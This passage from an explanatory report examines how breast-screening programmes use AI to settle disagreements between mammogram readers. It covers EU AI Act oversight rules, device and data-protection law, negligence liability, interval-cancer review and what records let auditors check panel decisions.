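| Southwest Sweden, MASAI trial | One | The reader or readers, without a meeting |
| Norway, randomised trial | One | A consensus meeting if the score is above 9.8 |
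| Germany, 12 sites | Two | The reader who gets the alert |
| UK, EDITH trial | One | A third expert or a panel |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women the AI rated highest-risk, although they had been told to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. A protocol can therefore give the AI considerable formal weight while radiologists still make the final decision.

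The German readers can each reject an AI alert alone, but a second radiologist always reads the same mammogram. In Stockholm, one radiologist and the AI can together clear a woman, but dismissing an AI flag requires a meeting. The Stockholm system makes AI flags harder to dismiss, while the German one protects better against cancers that the AI misses.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted uses on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 14 does not require a person to check every case, but an AI veto that a panel could not reverse would be hard to reconcile with it.

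Mammography software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that this date covers most medical devices that use AI.

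Some of the requirements may never apply in full. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the oversight requirement, where product law already provides equal protection. The law requires the Commission to specify these cases by 2 August 2027, although Orrick gives the year as 2028. According to a recital in the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the aim is to avoid duplicate obligations without reducing protection.

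The Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 26, which requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An arbitration panel would be an obvious choice for this role.

The European Commission's pending *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the medical device rules and move devices to a different list in the AI Act, Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products on that list, and Article 14 is not one of them. If the proposal passes unchanged, the rules on overseeing mammography software will have to come mainly from device law.

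### What the software's approval covers

Medical device law limits how a hospital may use the software. The manufacturer states each device's intended purpose in the label, instructions and promotional material, and the assessment before sale covers that purpose. Approval as an aid to a radiologist does not automatically cover use as an independent reader, and approval as a reader does not automatically cover use in arbitration.

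Accuracy on ordinary mammograms is a poor guide to accuracy on disputed ones, as the Stockholm counts showed. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that settled disagreements using reading software that was not approved for that purpose could therefore become responsible for showing that the software was safe in that role.

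The EU's radiation protection directive (2013/59/Euratom) also requires every medical X-ray to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes evaluating the result. The practitioner can be a doctor or another health professional entitled to do the work under national law. The directive does not require two readers, but it gives software no clinical responsibility.

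National rules can be stricter. German screening rules require two physicians to read each mammogram independently, so Germany would have to change them to adopt the Stockholm arrangement of one radiologist and AI. Swedish rules evidently allow it, since the hospital uses it in routine care. In England, the requirement for two readers comes from NHS programme guidance, which the health service could revise without new legislation.

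### When an AI's result becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrower for health data. To use them, a programme needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

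If two radiologists examine a mammogram, see the AI's low score and agree that nothing looks suspicious, people have made the decision, even though the AI may have influenced them. If the software sends out the normal result before anyone looks at the images, the decision is automated. That automated decision could also be significant, because a woman with cancer might lose months or years of treatment.

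The AI arbitrator falls between these cases. Two people have read the mammogram but disagreed, and the software's vote alone determines whether the woman is recalled. In SCHUFA, a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a deciding vote by AI would probably fall under Article 22 even though people had read the images earlier. A veto probably would too, at least when it cancelled a recall that a panel wanted.

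By the same reasoning, panels that meet only as a formality are a risk. If arbitrators spend a few seconds on each case and always follow the AI, it is doubtful that they are making the decision. The dismissal rates in Stockholm and London suggest the opposite problem, but a programme whose panels nearly always accepted a low AI score would have reason to check whether the panels were making the decisions.

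In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules based on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". It relaxes restrictions on many automated decisions but keeps tight limits on those that use health data. An AI that closed cases without human review would therefore need a clear legal basis in England as well.

### When a panel dismisses a flag that turns out to be cancer

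No court seems to have ruled on a case in which a screening panel dismissed a correct AI flag. In England, a patient who claimed negligence would have to show that the panel's decision fell below a reasonable professional standard and that the delay in diagnosis harmed her. To judge the standard, courts usually ask whether a responsible body of similar professionals would have acted the same way, and whether that practice has a logical basis.

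The AI's flag would be evidence that there was something to consider, but not that the panel was careless to dismiss it. Most of the AI's flags in the London study were wrong, and upholding all of them would have more than doubled the recall rate. A dismissal would be harder to defend if the AI had marked an obvious tumour, if nobody had examined the marked spot, or if the local protocol required a recall.

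Courts can still be strict about screening. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, a 1999 case about cervical smears, the Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence against a service whose screeners had passed slides with abnormal cells. The experts agreed that a screener should pass a slide only with "absolute confidence" that it was normal. Mammograms are harder to judge by this standard because many healthy women have findings that nobody can call normal with certainty.

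The patient would also have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome. If the AI had marked harmless tissue and the cancer was elsewhere, as in many of the overruled London cases, recalling her might not have found the cancer.

If a claim against an NHS reader succeeds, the hospital trust would normally pay it through a shared NHS scheme, although a professional regulator can still investigate the reader. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, the director of breast screening is accountable for the quality of the service, including how well arbitration works. This accountability does not make the director personally liable for each misread mammogram.

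The software's manufacturer would have a simple defence if its product had flagged the cancer and people had dismissed the flag. It would face a greater risk of liability if the AI had missed a cancer and a panel had relied on its low score. A revised EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. The patient would still need to prove that the software was defective, and showing that it misses some cancers is not enough, because no reader finds them all.

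### How mock jurors judged a radiologist who disagreed with AI

For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI had been involved, some that AI had also missed the abnormality, and others that AI had found it. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

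| AI's role | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct AI flag. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, they were not much less harsh than when no AI was used. They blamed the radiologist less often if they were told how often the software was wrong. A hospital defending a panel's decision would therefore want to present the AI's false-alarm rate, which it can do only if it has recorded the false alarms.

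The experiment is a limited guide to a real trial because participants read a short description and decided alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case. The radiologist in the story also worked alone, whereas a screening panel has several members, and another reader has usually passed the mammogram.

The results are an even weaker guide outside the United States. Judges, not juries, decide medical negligence claims in England and Germany. Sweden and Norway compensate many injured patients through public or insurance schemes without requiring proof of individual fault. The results may be a better guide to how a panel expects others to judge it than to how a European court would rule.

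That expectation could still affect recalls. The London pairs dismissed AI flags on about 2,400 women. If fear of blame had led them to recall one in ten of these women, the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 4.4%. A random 240 of these women would have included about nine who had cancer within 39 months.

### Telling the woman

England has a process, separate from any lawsuit, for determining whether a screening mistake occurred. The NHS guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening*, requires at least two reviewers to examine the old mammograms independently. They record anything suspicious before they see the images taken at diagnosis. If all of them would have recalled the woman because the cancer was obvious, the service classifies the original reading as "unsatisfactory".

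The service must then follow the duty of candour, a legal obligation to tell patients about certain safety incidents and apologise. If the sign was subtle or clear only in hindsight, the reading counts as satisfactory with learning points. The service can still share the review results with the woman if she wants them.

About three in every 1,000 women screened in England develop an interval cancer, and about 7% of these cancers are ones that most readers would have detected on the earlier mammogram. That is roughly one in every 4,800 women screened. 张 reports that about 2.1 million women are screened each year in the UK, so if the English rates held across the UK, this would affect around 440 women a year.

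AI complicates the review of a panel's decision when a cancer appears later. Reviewers who see the AI's box around the spot where the cancer appeared may find the cancer more obvious than it was. But they need to know about the box to judge whether the panel overlooked a correct warning. A service could have them assess the unmarked mammogram first and then show them what the panel had seen.

### What a useful record contains

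Readers in England must give a reason when they flag a case. The image-reading guidance calls for clear documentation of the final outcome but contains no requirement to explain a dismissal. This is a serious gap for AI-only flags, because the panel dismisses most of them and there may be no human reader's note explaining what looked suspicious.

To reconstruct a decision years later, an auditor would need several kinds of information:

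| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who or what raised each flag, and when | Separates AI-only flags from flags by one or more people |
| AI version, operating point, score and marked location | Allows comparison after an update or a change of threshold |
| X-ray machine and available prior images | Helps explain a sudden rise in flags or dismissals |
| What each reader and the panel could see | Distinguishes independent opinions from influenced ones |
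| Panel members, their decision and their reason | Makes it possible to compare panels and learn from mistakes |
| Assessment result and any later cancer, with its location | Shows whether the flag pointed to the cancer |

The record of each decision needs to include the AI's score and operating point as well as whether the AI flagged the case. Suppose an AI raises 500 AI-only flags in six months, and the panel recalls 50 of the women (10%). The service then lowers the operating point, and the AI raises the same number of strong flags plus 500 weaker ones. The panel still recalls 50 women from the strong flags and recalls 10 from the weaker ones, so the proportion recalled falls to 6% (60 of 1,000). Without the scores and operating point, an auditor could easily conclude that the panel had become stricter, when only the mix of flags had changed.

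A record of what the panel saw should include whether the radiologist judged the mammogram normal before or after seeing the AI's score, because a judgement made afterwards may not be independent. Storing the AI's mark does not guarantee that the panel saw it, since some viewing programs in Germany did not reliably display annotations made in others.

The reason for a dismissal could be picked from a short list, with options such as "unchanged from prior images", "harmless calcification" or "nothing visible at the marked spot". This would take little time and would have helped explain the 93 overruled cancers in London. In Germany, the record could also matter in court, because the law presumes that a doctor did not take a medically necessary step if the doctor did not record it.

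Services must also keep the AI's output long enough to cover interval cancers, which in England can appear up to three years after screening. The AI Act will only require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for six months, unless other laws set a different period. In EDITH, the company that runs the cloud service for AI reading deletes the images and personal details within 30 days, so the screening service or the trial team has to save the AI's results. The University of Warwick plans to keep the study data for 20 years.

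In the English system, trainees can enter their results, but the software doesn't use them to determine whether a case needs arbitration. A service could record an AI's results in a similar way during a trial period, before letting them influence decisions.

### Checking whether panels treat flags equally

With these records, a service can calculate the consensus recall proportion, the PPV and the rate of later cancers for each source of flags. The recall proportion is available almost immediately. A low proportion for AI-only flags, as in Stockholm, means that panels dismiss these flags more often, but it doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

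The PPV takes a few weeks or months longer to obtain, because women must first complete their assessments. A much higher PPV for AI-only recalls is a reason to check whether the panel applied a stricter standard, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Cancers later found in women whom panels did not recall are better evidence. In the invented example based on the Stockholm results, they were the only outcome that differed between the two mixes of AI flags. An auditor should also check whether each cancer appeared at the marked spot and whether reviewers could see it on the original mammogram. Otherwise, the auditor could blame the panel for dismissing a misplaced mark.

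Women who were recalled and then cleared at the assessment clinic need a separate category, because the panel did not dismiss the flag. If one of them later develops cancer in the same breast, the English guidance provides for a different review.

Large numbers are necessary because later cancers are rare. Suppose a service screens 20,000 women a year and dismisses AI-only flags for 5% of them and flags by one human reader for 2%. If the true rate of later cancer is 2.2% after a dismissed AI flag, as in London, and 1.3% after a dismissed human flag, as in the English hospital trust that Williams and colleagues studied, the service would need about 5,200 dismissed AI flags and 2,100 dismissed human flags to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take about five years, and the last women would then need three more years of follow-up.

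A national programme or a large trial could do it much faster. With 220,000 women in each group, EDITH would have about 11,000 dismissed AI flags and 4,400 dismissed human flags at the same rates. Its registered outcomes include the arbitration rate, reader behaviour and interval cancers, but not a breakdown of arbitration decisions by whether AI or a human raised the flag. The researchers could still calculate one if they record the source of every flag. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, so three years of follow-up for the last women enrolled would end in late 2031.
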